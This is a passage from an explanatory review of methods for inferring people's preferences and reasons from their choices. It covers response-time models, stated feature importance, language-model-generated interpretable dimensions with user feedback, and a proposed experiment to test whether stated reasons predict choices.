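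Their remedy is to make the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user with confirmation bias, who dismisses failures more readily the more they trust the option, keeps choosing it if they trusted it enough to begin with. The test doesn't work for every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure learns the same thing from a run of failures as an unbiased user. Even when the test works, it shows how someone learns from results, which is part of the planner, but not what they value in those results.

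### Response times

People decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Psychologists have found this difference in speed in judgements about which of two numbers is larger and in choices between colours.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses the pattern to replace an assumption that choice data cannot test. Suppose the woman chooses between the same two flats 100 times and takes A 60 times. She could still prefer B on average, because her view of the flats may vary from day to day. If A seems one point better on 60 occasions and B seems four points better on the other 40, B is ahead by one point on average. Analysts usually exclude this possibility by assuming that the variation is symmetric.

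Response times can exclude it with evidence. If B were far ahead whenever she chose it, she would choose it quickly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B on average if, for every time limit, she has chosen A within the limit at least as often as B. To see why, let *v* be how much better A seems on a given occasion. Its average is

$$E[v] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(v > w) - P(v < -w)\big]\,dw$$

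Choosing A within some time limit means *v* was above a threshold *w*, and choosing B within the same limit means *v* was below −*w*. If A leads at every limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either. The analyst only needs to know that stronger preferences lead to faster choices, not how much faster.

With symmetric variation, response times can also predict a person's choice between two options she has not compared directly. Suppose she prefers flat Z to both X and Y, but chooses Z over Y quickly and Z over X slowly. Her preference for Z over Y must then be stronger than her preference for Z over X, so she should prefer X to Y. The right measure of speed is the time within which she chooses Z in half of all repetitions of a comparison.

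Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that this method had correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks. They tested it on two datasets of gambles, where it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, while the standard methods predicted at most 60% and 59%. The method requires people to make the same choice many times. It also only ranks the options, so it could predict which flat the woman will take but not what she likes about it.

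Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use response times to estimate the weights on attributes. They assume a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with some random variation until it reaches a barrier and the person decides. If *u* is the lead of option A and *a* is the height of the barrier, then

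$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad E[\text{time}] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. The table shows what the second one adds when the barrier is 1.

| Lead of A | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

In fifty choices, a person with a lead of 2 would pick B about once and a person with a lead of 4 probably never, so their choices look almost the same, but their decision times differ by a factor of two. When preferences are weak, decision times vary little with their strength, and Li and colleagues found that the times added little information in those cases. In simulations based on three real datasets, a program that used response times identified a person's favourite option more reliably than programs that used choices alone.

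Response times still can't show whether size or quiet drove the woman's choices in her first four pairs, because rules that favor flat A by the same amount also predict the same response time. Li and colleagues' proof that their estimates are accurate assumes that the questions vary enough to determine every weight, which estimates from choices alone also require.

Response times are more helpful with anonymous groups. If 60% of raters slightly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer another, a count of their choices favours the first answer, even though the second may have the higher average value. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can be used to recover the average preference even if each rater makes only one choice. The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before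 deciding, because otherwise a cautious rater with strong views would look like a hasty one with weak views. According to the paper, standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times.

Slow answers also have other causes. Raters need more time to read long texts, and Li and colleagues warn that people working online may not stay focused. The longer times that Boerstler and colleagues recorded for changed answers may reflect difficult cases as well as weak preferences.

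Recording where people look comes closer to their reasons. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) measured how long 30 participants attended to each of six criteria as they compared options. Such data could distinguish a woman who never reads the size column from one who reads it but doesn't care about size. But someone may study a number for several seconds and then disregard it.

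### Asking which features mattered

The most direct way to find out whether someone chose an option for its size or its quiet is to ask. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which option was better and which features mattered in the comparison. Their program then treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant and used this to create new data.

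Suppose the woman takes flat A in pair 1 (size 7, quiet 8) over flat B (size 4, quiet 5) and gives only quiet as her reason. The program swaps the sizes and records that she would take a small, quiet flat over a large, noisy one. This is a pair like pair 5, and adding it to the data rules out the size rule. But she has never faced that choice. The new record only restates what she said, so if she is wrong about her reasons, the program will learn the mistake as though it were behaviour. It will also go wrong if she cares about size but didn't think to mention it.

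Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people who judged imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. Reward models that used people's descriptions of the important features learned more from the same number of comparisons, especially when only one or a few features mattered. Giving these descriptions did not take significantly longer than choosing alone, but comparing the mushrooms feature by feature did. However, the researchers had given participants a formula for scoring the mushrooms, so the study shows that people can pass on criteria they have been given, which is easier than knowing why they like one flat more than another.

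### From weights to words

Peng and colleagues also supplied the list of features. Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model write one, in four main steps:

1. **Collect possible reasons.** The program picks 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different. The language model imagines a large and varied group of people and writes five reasons for choosing each option.
2. **Turn them into dimensions.** The model groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into ten or fifteen named dimensions, each with a low and a high end. One dimension for films is emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* as an example of the low end and *The Color Purple* of the high end.
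3. **Score the options.** The model judges which of two films has more emotional depth, and does the same for many other pairs. A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into a score for each film.
4. **Connect the scores to the encoder.** For every dimension, a regression finds the weighted sum of the encoder's 4,096 numbers that best matches the scores.

The analyst can now describe the difference between two films with ten numbers instead of 4,096, so twenty choices narrow down a participant's preferences much more. This assumes that the ten dimensions cover everything that matters to the participant, because the model ignores any other consideration. The language model also generates the reasons in the first step before any participant has chosen anything, so they are guesses about people in general.

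The dimensions also allow people to correct the model. After someone chooses a film, the program picks the three dimensions on which the two films differ most and displays what it would infer, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, people keep or remove each statement. In another, they can move it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages these responses into a set of weights, θ̄, and then looks for the weights θ that minimise

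$$-\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. A larger *μ* gives the person's words more influence.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 450 people each judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable in twenty everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people each made twenty choices between films. In each experiment, about a third of the people only made choices, a third could also keep or remove inferences, and a third could change the level of the inferences. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each choice from the person's other nineteen.

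| Experiment and group | People | Compared with | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the new summary | Higher rating for the new prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, choices only | 153 | Random projection | +8.1 | – | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | 146 | Named dimensions without feedback | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | 151 | Named dimensions without feedback | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
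| Films, choices only | 152 | Random projection | +6.8 | – | +2.17 |
| Films, keep or remove | 151 | Named dimensions without feedback | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, change the level | 146 | Named dimensions without feedback | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

A random projection also reduces the 4,096 numbers to ten, but in arbitrary directions. Both models have the same number of weights, so the gains of 8.1 and 6.8 points come from using better directions. These gains don't show that the names describe people's reasons. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten unnamed directions in which the options vary most. These predicted choices between films about as well as the named dimensions did, but the named dimensions did better on dilemmas.

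Feedback improved accuracy in three of the four groups that gave it. It helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. By the end of the session, the choices had supplied much of the same information.

### Why people may endorse a summary that predicts no better

The exception was the group who kept or removed inferences about films. Their feedback lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance, but they clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their feedback.

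The accuracy figures in the table use values of *μ* and *λ* that the researchers chose after the experiment by testing them on other participants. During the experiment, the program used fixed values to produce the summaries. With these fixed values, feedback improved accuracy less, by 1.8 and 1.1 points for dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points for films. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant, but all four groups preferred the summaries with feedback.

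People may have preferred their edited profiles because they recognised their own edits. Someone who has just removed "You love humor intensity" several times will probably prefer a profile without it, whether or not humour affected her choices. The program also suggested every statement before people responded, so they may have accepted some that merely sounded plausible, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended faces they had rejected. A more charitable explanation is that people know things about their taste in films that twenty pairs can't reveal. If someone loves musicals but saw none, her profile could be right about that without predicting the twenty choices any better.

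On either explanation, a person's endorsement of a reason is weak evidence that the reason influenced her choices. It may be good evidence of how she would like a recommender to treat her, which a film service can sensibly ask about.

### A decisive experiment

To find out whether stated reasons or inferred criteria are closer to the operative ones, researchers would have to test them where they disagree. The experiment could run as follows:

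1. Participants make about 100 choices between options whose attributes vary separately, and the researchers fit a criterion to each person's choices.
2. Half of the participants then say what mattered to them, including any thresholds or shortcuts. Observers who have seen a participant's choices guess that person's reasons.
3. The researchers turn each account into a rule that predicts a choice for any pair, and register the rules before collecting more data.
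4. A few days later, everyone chooses from the same large set of new pairs, in which attractive attributes conflict. For each person, the researchers count only the pairs on which the rules disagree.
5. The other half of the participants give their reasons at the end.

Twenty such pairs per person would be enough to detect whether one rule is clearly better. A rule that is right 80% of the time has an 80% chance of getting at least fifteen of them right, compared with 2% for guessing. If the two rules never disagree for some participants, the experiment can't rank the rules for them, but it also matters less which one an analyst uses.

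If stated reasons predicted choices better than both the fitted criteria and the observers' guesses, that would be strong evidence that people knew something about their choices that wasn't in the record. If stated reasons predicted well only for people who had given them before the second session, giving the reasons had probably influenced the later choices. If all the rules predicted badly, the most likely cause would be a missing attribute or a change of mind.

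The comparison could easily be unfair to the fitted criteria. Weights estimated from 100 choices contain random errors, which will cause some of the disagreements, and analyzing only the pairs with disagreements selects for those errors. To account for this, the researchers would need to run the same analysis on simulated people who follow their fitted criteria exactly, as Cash and Oppenheimer did for simulated people who follow their stated weights. Stated reasons would have to do better against the fitted criteria with real participants than with simulated ones.

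Existing studies contain most parts of the decisive experiment. At the end of their experiments, Wojtowicz and colleagues picked two new pairs for each participant, where possible ones on which two models disagreed. But participants saw and rated the predictions without first choosing for themselves. Cash and Oppenheimer tested stated and fitted weights on a second session of choices, but did not separately examine the minority of choices on which the weights disagreed. Hwang and colleagues tested reasons on cases where colour and size did not go together, but used simulated choosers. Morris and colleagues had long series of real choices, detailed reports and observers, but no new pairs on which to test them. Adding a second session of conflicting pairs would bring their design close to the decisive experiment.
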